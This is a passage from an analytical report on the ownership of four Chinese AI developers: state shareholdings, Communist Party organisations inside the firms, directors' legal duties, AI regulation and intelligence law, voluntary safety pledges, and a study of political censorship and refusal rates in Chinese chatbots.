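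The average private manager preferred investors without government ties. The best-performing managers disliked such ties most, while state-owned managers did not mind them. Further surveys suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions. Random assignment makes this good evidence that managers expect interference, but the study does not show whether officials interfered after investing. It also covered only funds, and an AI developer may have different worries.

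Other research is more favourable to state investment. Beraja, Peng and colleagues compared government and private venture funds in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024). The government funds backed firms that looked weaker beforehand but then grew faster than privately backed firms, and private funds tended to invest after the government funds did. State investors may be finding overlooked companies, but it is equally possible that the companies won public contracts once a government owned part of them.

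In *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (2020), Bai, Hsieh and colleagues used registration records for all Chinese firms. The share of registered capital belonging to private owners with equity ties to the state rose by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. They estimate that the spread of these ties may have raised private-sector output by 4.2% a year. That estimate depends on their economic model, and the study does not measure who made the decisions. None of the three studies tests whether a state shareholder changes what a company builds or publishes.

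### Control, a licence or ordinary finance?

Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong lawyer quoted by Yang and Goh, expected the 1% stakes to turn many technology companies into something like lighter versions of state enterprises. TikTok gave a narrower explanation in a 2022 letter to US senators, saying that ByteDance's Chinese apps needed the state stake to get a news licence. The two accounts are compatible, because a regulator that requires a board seat in exchange for a licence gains some control over the licensed business, though not necessarily over the rest of the group.

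A company might also welcome the state as a part-owner, hoping that officials will then treat it more gently. There is little public evidence for or against this. The Chinese government has other ways to stop a company, as its order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus showed, so a golden share mainly adds early knowledge of a decision and a chance to object before the company makes it.

Price helps to distinguish golden shares from ordinary investments. ByteDance's and Tencent's subsidiaries sold golden shares for token sums. The national AI fund's first purchase in DeepSeek cost about 21,300 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, almost the same as Tencent and the other outside investors paid. That looks like an ordinary investment, whatever else the fund hoped to gain. Even the internet regulator's fund makes ordinary investments. It led a 600 million yuan round for the speech-recognition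 company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for the company to list.

### The four developers

None of the four is known to have a special management share, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

| Developer | Evidence against a special management share | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The November 2026 shareholder list has no vehicle of the internet regulator's fund | Subsidiaries, and any special rights of the national AI fund |
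| Zhipu | The prospectus discloses none, and investors' special rights ended with the listing | Informal influence of its many state investors |
| MiniMax | Yan and an employee own all of the company that holds the Chinese licences | Changes since the prospectus |
| Moonshot | No report of one | The full shareholder list and the investors' contracts |

战投观察 also lists six model developers among the internet fund's investments, and none of the four is among them. A golden share in MiniMax would most naturally be held in Yan's licence-holding company, but the prospectus lists no state shareholder there.

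State influence through a small stake is hardest to rule out at Moonshot. The company brought in state-backed investors while it was seeking approval to list, and they could have asked in return for the right to appoint a director or veto decisions. Its prospectus should disclose any such right, including one that ends when the company lists.

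## What does a Communist Party organisation do inside a private AI company?

A Party organisation in a private company is a group of employees who belong to the Chinese Communist Party. They hold study sessions, recruit colleagues and report to Party officials in their city or district. Unlike a special management share, the organisation doesn't come with a board seat, and the law gives it no vote on budgets, products or appointments. Its influence comes from the officials above it and from its own members, who may include the company's top executives. Judging by how common these organisations are at similar companies, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax probably each have one or share one with other firms.

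### When a company has to have one

Article 18 of China's Company Law requires companies to support Party organisations, and the Party's constitution determines when a company must have one. In practice, support means providing things like a room, some working time and some money. The law sets no penalty for a company that has no Party organisation. It applies only to companies formed in mainland China, so it covers MiniMax's Shanghai subsidiaries but not their Cayman parent.

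The Party constitution calls for a Party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full Party members (official English text, China Daily 2023). The members elect its committee for three to five years, but their choice of secretary needs approval from the Party organisation one level up, which can also appoint a leader itself when it thinks this necessary.

The three-member threshold is easy to meet. The Party has about 100 million members, roughly 9% of Chinese adults, so a company with 200 staff would have about 18 members if its workforce were typical.

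Enforcement is looser than the written rules. Ma (2024), in *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, reports that some companies above the threshold have no organisation, either because nobody suitable can serve as secretary or because employees' memberships are still registered elsewhere. The authorities have seldom punished these companies. Companies below the threshold can share a branch with their neighbours, as six Party members from five internet firms did in Dezhou, Shandong, in 2020. A branch usually becomes a "general branch" at about 50 members and a committee at about 100.

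### How a state-owned company differs

The same law gives Party organisations a much larger role in companies that the state owns outright or controls.

| | State-controlled company | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Company Law | The Party organisation plays a leading role and discusses major business matters | The company must allow and support its activities |
| Party constitution | It discusses and decides major issues | It carries out Party policy, oversees the company's compliance with the law, and leads the trade union and youth league |
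| Major decisions | Normally go to the Party committee before the board | Go to the board or the shareholders |
| Senior appointments | The Party chooses or approves the top executives | The organisation can suggest candidates |

*From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng 2026) argues, partly from interviews with lawyers who work in or for state-owned enterprises, that Party organisations have replaced boards as the real decision-makers in those enterprises. This leaves independent directors with little to decide. Shareholders have no legal way to challenge a Party organisation, which answers to the Party bodies above it.

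A company's Party organisation acquires a leading role when the state controls the company; state investment alone is not enough. State-linked funds own far too little of Zhipu or DeepSeek to give the state control. But if local governments ever gained control of Zhipu, its Party organisation would acquire a leading role by law, even if the articles of association stayed the same.

The closest thing a Party organisation has to a right to be heard in a private company is through the trade union, which it leads. The Company Law requires a company to seek its union's opinion before deciding on a restructuring, a dissolution or other major business questions. A Party document from 2000 let one person head both the Party organisation and the union in a small company. The union can object to a decision, but this duty to consult doesn't give it a veto.

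### What members do all week

Most of the work is internal to the Party. Members study its documents and its leaders' speeches, visit historical sites, vet colleagues who want to join, and enforce discipline on one another. Under the Party constitution, they are also expected to listen to colleagues' complaints and recommend talented people.

Some Party branch activity is closer to business networking. Ma describes "joint party-building", in which branches from several companies organise site visits or conferences that may have nothing to do with the Party. Two online games companies in Xiamen, Dianchu and 4399, have done this. These events make the branches look active to their superiors and help the companies make contacts.

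Reporting to higher Party bodies matters more for control. Since 2012 the Party has created internet-sector committees in provinces, cities and counties to supervise Party organisations inside internet companies. The director of the local cyberspace administration heads each committee, so a company's Party secretary reports to the head of an agency whose goodwill the company needs. The secretary can also use this link to complain about unfair competition or ask what a new policy means.

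The Party secretary is often a senior manager. Ma quotes an official account of 722 internet companies that the cyberspace administrations had listed as important. By 2021 all of them had Party organisations, and at 76.7% of them a high-level manager was also the Party secretary.

In return, companies with Party organisations face simpler procedures for bank loans, according to Ma, and their leaders have a better chance of a seat in the bodies that advise on or pass legislation. In early 2020 Shenzhen's internet-sector committee recommended 17 entrepreneurs for such seats. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security software company 360 Group, is not a Communist Party member but joined the national advisory body in 2018, seven years after 360 formed its first Party organisation. He later proposed to that body that cities build digital security services, which 360 sells.

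### Budgets, products and appointments

A private company's Party organisation cannot approve a budget, stop a model release or dismiss a manager. Party guidelines from 2012 suggest inviting the secretary to important company meetings, but being invited does not give the secretary a vote. A secretary who also sits on the board can vote, but only as a director.

The Party organisation can recommend Party members for senior jobs, and Ma argues that this power has grown since 2012. The figures do not fully support this argument. At the games company 37 Interactive Entertainment, 46% of senior managers were Party members, but this could mean either that the organisation had helped members get promoted or that it had recruited existing managers into the Party.

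At content companies, the Party organisation's influence is strongest on products. Weibo created its Party committee in 2015, under pressure from Party bodies in Beijing, and put Party members into content moderation jobs. The Party expected them to remove harmful posts more diligently than other staff would. Nobody has published a comparison of the two groups' work.

The Party also has power over individual members who work at the company. Its rules oblige members to follow the organisation's decisions, and lower organisations to carry out the decisions of higher ones even when they disagree. A chief executive who belongs to the Party has this obligation whether or not the company's branch ever meets. As a director, the same person also owes the company loyalty and may not unlawfully disclose its secrets. The Company Law has no rule on which duty takes priority if the two conflict.

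A company can also choose to write more power into its articles of association, and these clauses leave a public record at listed companies.

### What the studies measured

In 2015 the Party began telling state-owned enterprises to give it a formal place in their articles of association, and it later circulated a template. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (2021), Lin and Milhaupt reduced the template to ten provisions and checked for them in the articles of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, up to the end of 2018.

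About 90% of the state-owned companies and nearly 6% of the private ones had adopted at least some of the provisions, although the policy did not apply to private companies. The first two columns of figures below cover only the companies that adopted any provisions. The last column is calculated from the study's counts and covers every private company in the sample.

| Provision | State-owned adopters | Private adopters | All private companies |
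|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% | 5.9% |
| Pay for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% | 4.8% |
| Board consults the Party committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% | 2.2% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% | 1.4% |
| Management consults the Party committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% | 0.8% |
| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Private companies mostly adopted the provisions that placed few demands on them. Lin and Milhaupt read this as a way to signal loyalty without handing decisions to the Party. Still, 53 private companies agreed that the board would consult the Party committee before major decisions. That is more than a gesture if they kept to it, but their articles of association can't show whether they did.

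Private companies were almost three percentage points more likely to adopt the provisions if a director or the chief executive had once held a government or Party post of some rank. Each 1% of the company that the state held directly raised the probability by about 0.3 points. Zhipu has more state shareholders than the other developers, so on this evidence it would be the most likely of the four to adopt such clauses, though still not very likely.

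The figures are old, and more companies may have changed their articles since December 2019, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly called on private companies to build up their Party organisations. The study also provides little information on how many companies have a Party organisation. According to Party statistics released in 2018, about 73% of private firms had one, so the great majority of these organisations had no special place in their company's articles.

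Changing a company's articles requires a two-thirds shareholder vote, and even state-owned companies have occasionally failed to get it. Shareholders of Tianjin Real Estate Development voted down the changes in January 2017. Officials then paused such votes at companies where the state held less than two thirds of the shares, and the Tianjin company's proposal passed almost unanimously in May. Liang could decide such a vote at DeepSeek by himself, and Zhipu's founders could probably block one at their company.

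Ma counted Party organisations at the 100 leading internet companies of 2020, as ranked by an official list. Of the 89 private companies, 76 (85%) had one. Three quarters of those 76 had formed their first in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping took power. The 30 highest-ranked companies all had a Party organisation. Among lower-ranked companies, line of business seemed to matter more than size, because the 13 companies with no organisation on record were seldom content providers.

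These counts show how widely the organisations have spread but reveal little about their power. Only 18 of the 100 companies mentioned party-building on their websites. Ma found the rest in news reports, so some of the 13 may have attracted no coverage.

Two other studies looked at the effects of Party organisations. *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance* used a 2006 national survey of private firms to compare those just below and just above the threshold in the three-member rule. These firms should be much alike except that those above the threshold have to form an organisation, so a jump in outcomes there is probably due to the organisation. Workers at firms above the threshold had better pensions, unemployment insurance and workplace safety. Fang's doctoral thesis, with a sample of 759 from private firms in the Ningxia region, found that party-building was associated with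 better company performance, though successful companies may have more time and money for party-building.

The 2006 result is the better evidence of cause and effect, and it suggests that a Party organisation acts somewhat like a trade union. But it is twenty years old and covers ordinary private firms. Neither study tested whether a Party organisation changes what a technology company builds or publishes.

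### The four developers

It has not been established whether DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax has a Party organisation, who would lead it or what it has done. The company registry can't settle the question because companies don't have to register Party organisations. Ma's ranking dates from 2020, when Zhipu was about a year old and the other three companies did not yet exist.

All four developers probably have Party organisations. Of the 23 private companies on Ma's list that were founded after 2012, 19 had one by 2020. The four developers also offer chatbots to the public, which puts them among the content providers that local Party officials press hardest to set up Party organisations.

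| Developer | Where an organisation would probably be | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The operating company in Hangzhou | Local Party news, or a prospectus if it lists in Shanghai |
| Zhipu | The listed company in Beijing | Its articles and annual reports, or local Party news |
| Moonshot | The Beijing company, now the head of the group | Its Hong Kong prospectus and articles |
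| MiniMax | The Shanghai subsidiaries | Local Party news; the Cayman parent's articles would not need to mention it |

The significance of any mention of the Party in Zhipu's articles of association depends on the wording. The securities regulator's model articles, which mainland companies are supposed to follow when they list in Hong Kong, include a sentence that repeats Article 18 and so adds nothing to the law. A clause requiring the board to consult a Party committee would go well beyond what the law requires.

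If DeepSeek and Moonshot listed in Shanghai, they would also come under the regulator's revised governance code as private companies. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, notes that the code requires companies to establish Party organisations. Only state-controlled companies have to write party-building into their articles of association.

### ByteDance and Alibaba

Party organisations at older technology companies are better documented. ByteDance has had a Party committee since 2017, and in 2018 its secretary was Zhang Fuping, a vice-president and editor-in-chief. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator shut down ByteDance's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to strengthen party-building, give the editor-in-chief more responsibility and expand the content review team from 6,000 people to 10,000. Zhang Fuping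 called for correct political direction in every product line.

ByteDance already had a Party committee when it was running the app, but the committee did not prevent whatever the regulator objected to. The change came after the regulator used its formal powers. But the promises that followed strengthened an executive who was also the Party secretary, so the committee may have mattered more afterwards than before.

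Alibaba formed a Party branch in 2000, a year after its founding, and had 3,300 Party members by 2018. Its co-founder Jack Ma is also a member. These ties did not prevent Ma from criticising China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020, or protect the group afterwards. Within two weeks the authorities halted the $37 billion listing of its affiliate Ant, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba about 18.2 billion yuan for monopolistic practices.

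### Command or display?

One interpretation is that the Party uses these organisations to command companies. Their secretaries need approval from above, their superiors in the internet sector also regulate content, and their members have to obey. Ma takes a version of this view, arguing that companies gain access but the Party gains more, since it can start, change or end the arrangement and no company can hold it to account. The other interpretation is that the organisations are mostly for show, and that companies put on activities, adopt the harmless clauses and carry on as before. Earlier research summarised by Ma found that, before 2012, managers who were also Party secretaries often put commercial interests first and merely repeated leaders' speeches.

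The public cases suggest that Party branches in companies are for show, or at least that the Party can get its way without them. Regulators issued the decisive orders at both ByteDance and Alibaba. Senior officials can also reach founders directly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and one with Xi Jinping a month later. Security and intelligence laws bind a company whether or not it has a branch. However, the public cases are a biased sample, because the press reports regulators' fines but would have nothing to report if a Party secretary privately stopped a feature before launch.

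An organisation can also be useful to the Party without giving orders. If its members tell local officials early about a planned product, a dispute among staff or a founder's political views, those officials can decide whether to use their formal powers. This role would fit most of the evidence on both sides. It would also make a branch at an AI developer useful to the Party even if its members spent nearly all their time on study sessions.

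A letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, citing the study by Lin and Milhaupt, argued that companies should disclose directors' government or Party rank and any posts they hold on an internal Party committee. This would help show who has ties to the Party. It would not show who influences whom, because an executive who becomes Party secretary may bring the Party into management or keep the Party organisation under management's control.

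Minutes showing that a board changed a decision after the Party committee objected would be stronger evidence. So would a comparison of similar developers with and without Party organisations, like the 2006 study but looking at what their models refuse to answer, though it would be hard to find enough developers without one. A dispute over the Party secretary might be the most practical thing to watch for. Higher Party bodies can replace a secretary, and if one imposed an outsider on a developer against its founder's wishes, it would be hard to argue that the organisation at that company was just for display.

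## What legal duties do these companies and their controllers carry?

The people who control these developers owe duties of loyalty and care to their companies, and for the most part only shareholders can enforce those duties. Mainland law has no type of company that ties a business to a mission, so no rule obliges a founder to keep publishing models or to put safety ahead of growth. The heaviest duties are to the Chinese state and cover content, data and help for the security services. They apply regardless of who owns the company.

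### Duties to the company

The Company Law, which the NPC Standing Committee revised in 2023, requires directors, supervisors and senior executives to be loyal and diligent. Diligence means acting in the company's best interests with the reasonable care of an ordinary manager. Jiang and Xu, in *DSOs' duties and liabilities under new Company Law*, explain that the law defines loyalty through specific rules and a catch-all provision. For example, directors may not take bribes or divert the company's money, and they must hand over anything they gain by doing so.

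Controllers could previously avoid most of this by holding no office. Article 180 now extends both duties to a controlling shareholder or actual controller who is not a director but "actually executes the affairs of the company". Under Article 192, if a controller instructs a director or executive to do something that harms the company or its shareholders, both are liable for the whole loss. Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025) describes this as bringing "shadow controllers" within the rules on directors' liability.

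Article 180 should apply to Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek without a registered post, but it extends only the general duties to him. A separate rule requires only directors, supervisors and senior executives to report contracts with their own businesses and get them approved. If Liang holds none of those posts, a deal between DeepSeek and his hedge fund group, High-Flyer, might not need approval under that rule. He would still have to compensate DeepSeek if he used the relationship to harm it.

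Approval would be a weak check anyway, because if fewer than three directors without a conflict of interest are present, the decision passes to the shareholders, and Liang directs nearly all of their votes.

Guarantees are an exception. If DeepSeek proposed to guarantee Liang's personal debts, neither he nor any shareholder he controls could vote on the guarantee. The National AI Industry Investment Fund would then decide alone.

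Article 192 would not normally apply to a regulator that pressed a director to act against the company's interests, because the regulator would be neither the company's controlling shareholder nor its actual controller.

### What minority shareholders can do

Since 2024, shareholders' right to sue directors on the company's behalf has also covered harm to the company's wholly owned subsidiaries. In a limited liability company, shareholders can also make the company buy them out at a reasonable price if a controlling shareholder abuses its rights and seriously damages the company or other shareholders.

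At DeepSeek, the national fund is the only shareholder independent of Liang, so it is the only one likely to use either remedy. Tencent and the other outside investors are limited partners. They can sue on their partnership's behalf if its manager neglects to, but it is uncertain whether a court would let them do so when the partnership would itself be suing on DeepSeek's behalf. The buy-out right will also disappear when DeepSeek becomes a joint stock company.

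Zhipu's investors have already lost that right, but several of them hold enough shares to sue its directors.

*Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) argues that the stock market still does too little to deter fraud by controlling shareholders because minority shareholders are poorly protected. One of its cases, Kangmei Pharmaceutical, also shows progress. In 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered the company to pay about 2.46 billion yuan to some 52,000 investors over false accounts, after an investor-protection body backed by the securities regulator took up their claim. Such collective suits are designed for companies on mainland exchanges, so DeepSeek could face one if it listed in Shanghai. Zhipu is not exposed to them because it trades only in Hong Kong.

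Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission can ask a court to ban directors for up to 15 years if they are responsible for a listed company's business being run unfairly to its shareholders. This power covers both Zhipu and MiniMax, wherever they are incorporated.

### A founder who puts research before profit

A founder who spends everything a mainland company earns on research and pays no dividends for ten years is very unlikely to be breaking the law. Directors owe their duties to the company, and Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide written by the law firm Han Kun, describes their task as ensuring the company's sustainable growth and long-term value. Research that might produce a better model easily fits that description.

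Shareholders who want dividends have few ways to get them. The shareholders' meeting must approve any distribution of profit, and the founder may control the meeting. Courts generally reject a claim for dividends that the meeting has not approved, unless another shareholder abused its rights to block them. A dissenting shareholder can demand a buy-out if the company has made profits for five years in a row and distributed none, but a developer that spends all its income on research reports no profit, so its shareholders cannot use this right. Holders of a tenth of the votes can ask a court to dissolve a company in serious difficulty, but courts do not accept such a case merely because a shareholder has received no dividends.

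The founder would face more legal risk if the money or technology went elsewhere. Lending DeepSeek's chips to High-Flyer for free, for example, would be hard to defend as serving DeepSeek's interest. Publishing a model's weights also gives competitors something valuable, but a company can reasonably expect to gain users, recruits and reputation. The law's ban on unlawfully disclosing company secrets would matter only if someone released the weights without authority.

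MiniMax's parent is a Cayman company, so its directors must do what they honestly believe is best for the company. Cayman courts usually take that to mean the interests of its shareholders as a whole, including future ones. They also give weight to English decisions, and *Hutton v West Cork Railway* (1883) allowed directors to be generous with a company's money only where the company benefited. Yan Junjie could therefore defend ten years of research as a way to build a more valuable business. His case would be weaker if he openly said he was sacrificing shareholders' interests for humanity's sake.

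A MiniMax shareholder who sued on the company's behalf would need the court's permission to continue. The other main option is to ask the court to wind up the company on "just and equitable" grounds, and the court can order a buy-out instead. Both options are slow and expensive, while selling the shares in Hong Kong is simple. The two legal systems therefore differ less in practice than in their written rules, and a founder who honestly overspends on research is fairly safe under either.

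DeepSeek's investors would find it especially hard to claim that Liang misled them, because he told them in May that he cared only about making the models more intelligent.

### Duties to the public

Article 20 of the Company Law requires companies to "take into full consideration" the interests of employees, consumers and other stakeholders, along with the environment and other public interests. *What China's Experiment in Stakeholder Governance Can Teach Us* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the legal scholar Min Yan, points out that directors may put these interests first even at the expense of shareholders' returns. English law, by contrast, requires directors to act for the benefit of the shareholders as a whole.

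Article 20 gives directors more freedom than obligation. It carries no penalty and sits among the law's general provisions, apart from the articles on directors' duties. A user who thought DeepSeek had ignored the public interest could not sue under it. Min Yan proposes a new state agency to enforce such duties, which implies that no one enforces them now.

The article still has some legal effect. By 2019, Chinese courts had cited its predecessor in at least 45 judgments, to support conclusions they also based on other rules. A director could also cite it to defend delaying a profitable model that seemed dangerous.

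More specific laws give the public stronger protection. For instance, if a company mishandles many people's personal information, public prosecutors and consumer organisations can sue it on those people's behalf.

### Is there a Chinese public benefit corporation?

Mainland law has no equivalent of the American public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nearest Chinese idea is the social enterprise. Xu (2023), in *An Insight into the Need for Introducing Legislation for Social Enterprises*, found no national law on social enterprises and no legal status for them. Eight provincial or city policies and several private schemes provided for certification, each with its own standards. Certification does not change directors' duties to the company.

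The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Zhipu as for-profit companies, while Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. The American form is a weak constraint, because in Delaware only shareholders can enforce the public purpose, generally those with at least 2% of the shares, and a company can abandon the form, as xAI did in May 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have added a stronger constraint by giving an outside body power over the board. At Anthropic this is a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and at OpenAI it is a nonprofit foundation.

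A Chinese founder could create something similar with ordinary legal tools, for example by writing the mission into the company's articles of association, which bind its shareholders and directors. *Reconciling Dual Loyalties* (Hines 2024) discusses using the articles this way to impose duties on the directors of state-invested companies. Directors who broke such a clause would have to compensate the company for any loss, and a shareholder could ask a court to cancel a resolution that contradicted it. But shareholders with two thirds of the votes can normally remove the clause, so at DeepSeek, Liang could remove it whenever he wanted.

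Giving a controlling stake to a charitable foundation would be harder to undo. Chinese foundations can own shares. In 2011 the industrialist Cao Dewang gave 300 million shares in his listed glassmaker, Fuyao, to a foundation, though this did not give it control of the company. None of the four developers is known to have such an arrangement.

Founders' promises are therefore mostly statements of intent. Liang told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in July 2024 that DeepSeek would not become closed-source, but users would have no claim if he changed his mind. They could keep using the copies of R1 they already have, because DeepSeek published that model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it and includes no right to withdraw that permission. A promise to pursue artificial general intelligence is even harder to enforce, because there is no agreement on what would count as keeping it.

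A stock market listing makes a company a little more accountable for its promises. A company that described an open-model strategy in its prospectus while planning to abandon it could be liable to investors. If it later changed its plans in good faith, it would usually only have to disclose the change.

### What every provider owes the state

In July 2023, seven regulators led by the CAC, China's internet regulator, issued the country's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad.

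Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. They are responsible, as content producers, for what their models generate. If they discover illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. They must also get training data from lawful sources and, if inspected, explain where it came from and how their algorithms work.

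A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as a chatbot for the general public, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. Officials test the model and can hold it back, so in practice the filing works much like a licence. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed it, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had used a simpler route, registration with a local office, which is open to products that call a model already on file. Each app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

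A national standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*, sets out what a safe service should do. It grew out of a February 2024 technical document that required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports penalties for labelling violations at two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also links the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling rules. Mills adds that in September the CAC published the third version of its AI safety framework, which extends to agents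 and open-source models. The earlier versions were non-binding guidance.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI mainly gives duties to the state, which must support research and computing infrastructure and strengthen ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision. The penalties probably matter more to companies. If a company fails to stop banned content and the effects are especially serious, the maximum fine is now 10 million yuan, up from 500,000, and the managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. An order to suspend its app would do far more damage than these fines to a developer that raises billions.

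Two laws from 2021 govern how companies handle data. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information, and a serious violation can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. The Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. If an American court ordered DeepSeek to hand over users' chats stored in China, the company might therefore have to break either American or Chinese law.

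### How far does the intelligence law reach?

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. People who obstruct the work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime.

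Soon after the law passed, the analyst Murray Scot Tanner argued that it moved China's security legislation from defence to offence by giving companies and citizens a duty to help with intelligence work, which the law does not clearly define. American officials have since relied on the law's broad wording in warnings about Chinese technology. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun read the law more narrowly in a 2018 declaration for Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. They noted that any help has to be "in accordance with the law" and that Article 8 protects the lawful rights of organisations. They argued that Chinese law did not allow the government to order a manufacturer to plant back doors. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that China had not asked companies to spy and would not do so.

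Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued in response to the Huawei declaration that the law's wording matters less than whether a company could refuse a request. A company that thought a request unlawful would need a court willing to rule against the security services, and Chinese courts are not independent of the Party. His argument is the most convincing, because it holds on either reading of Article 7. No published judgment is known to have limited the duty.

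The dispute makes little practical difference for chats stored in China. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to give police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance", and the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when those agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. The agencies must follow strict approval procedures, but these are internal to the state. The reach of Article 7 matters more for requests that the other laws do not clearly cover, such as altering a model or collecting information abroad.

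None of this is evidence that a developer has received or obeyed such a request, and the secrecy rule makes outsiders unlikely to find out if one had. Someone who runs DeepSeek's published weights on their own computer sends no chats to the company, so it has none of theirs to hand over.

### Which duties depend on ownership

| Duty | What triggers it | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and diligence under the Company Law | A company formed in mainland China | Directors and executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax's mainland subsidiaries |
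| The same duties without a formal post | Control of a mainland company and running its affairs | Liang, most clearly |
| Cayman directors' duties | A Cayman parent | MiniMax's directors |
| Buying out shareholders after a controller's abuse | A limited liability company | DeepSeek, until it converts |
| Stock exchange disclosure | A listing | Zhipu and MiniMax |
| Limits on foreign ownership | Foreign shareholders in a restricted business | Moonshot, most immediately |
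| Considering stakeholders | A company formed in mainland China | All four groups |
| Pursuing a mission | A clause in the articles, or a controlling foundation | None known |
| Filing, security assessment, content rules and labels | A generative AI service for the mainland public | Every such provider, with assessment and filing only for services that could sway opinion |
| Cybersecurity duties | Running a network in mainland China | Every operator |
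| Personal information and data rules | Handling data in China, or some data about people there | Every company that does so |
| Support for intelligence work | Being an organisation or citizen | Everyone covered by Chinese law |

A foreign buyer of Moonshot would inherit every duty in the last four rows.

### Voluntary safety promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, to publish how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu was the only one of the 16 from mainland China. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, 01.AI, joined later, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign.

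In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China published its own pledge. The first 17 companies to sign included DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent. The pledge covers safety teams, testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, data security and transparency. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not include a promise to stop development.

Neither document is legally binding or gives anyone a right to sue. A promise could become binding if a company repeated it in a customer's contract. If a company advertised a safety test that it did not carry out, that could count as false publicity under Chinese competition law. A regulator could also turn part of a pledge into a rule, as happened with content labels, which some companies used before labelling became compulsory.

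The Seoul promise to stop addresses a situation that China's binding rules largely do not. Those rules specify in detail what a chatbot may say to the public, but they set no general threshold of catastrophic risk at which a company must stop training a model. The boards make that decision at Zhipu and MiniMax, and Liang makes it at DeepSeek.

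## Does ownership explain how the developers behave?

The evidence so far suggests that ownership explains little about how these companies behave. Developers with very different owners censor the same subjects, publish their models' weights and disclose little about safety. When developers differ, a model's release date, a shortage of chips or the developer's line of business usually explains the difference at least as well as ownership does.

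The four companies answer to the same regulators, so if their conduct varied with their owners, ownership might be the reason. If companies with different owners behaved the same way, regulation or competition would be the more likely cause. But there are only four companies, and they differ in much besides their owners. Zhipu has the most state shareholders, but it is also the oldest, came out of a university and is on the US Entity List. Any of these could make it behave differently.

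Zhipu could also stand out by coincidence. If one of the four developers stands out on a test for reasons unrelated to ownership, there is a one in four chance that it will be Zhipu. Over four such tests, the chance that Zhipu stands out at least once is 68%. Similar conduct wouldn't rule out ownership as an explanation, because a shareholder at one company could be asking for what a regulator demands at another.

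### Political censorship

In the widest comparison, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations for most models. When asked in Chinese, the start-up Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

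Two checks suggest that regulation explains the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be unlikely if the Chinese models were simply less capable. It also persisted when the questions were in English, so censored Chinese-language training text can't be the whole explanation. Pan and Xu still caution that their study does not prove that regulation was the cause.

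Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM that came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, which may explain Zhipu's low figure better than its ownership does. Most of Zhipu's state-linked money also arrived later, from 2024, so the figure is almost no evidence of what those shareholders wanted. Pan and Xu suggest ChatGLM's academic origins as another possible reason. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the study's range for Chinese models as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.

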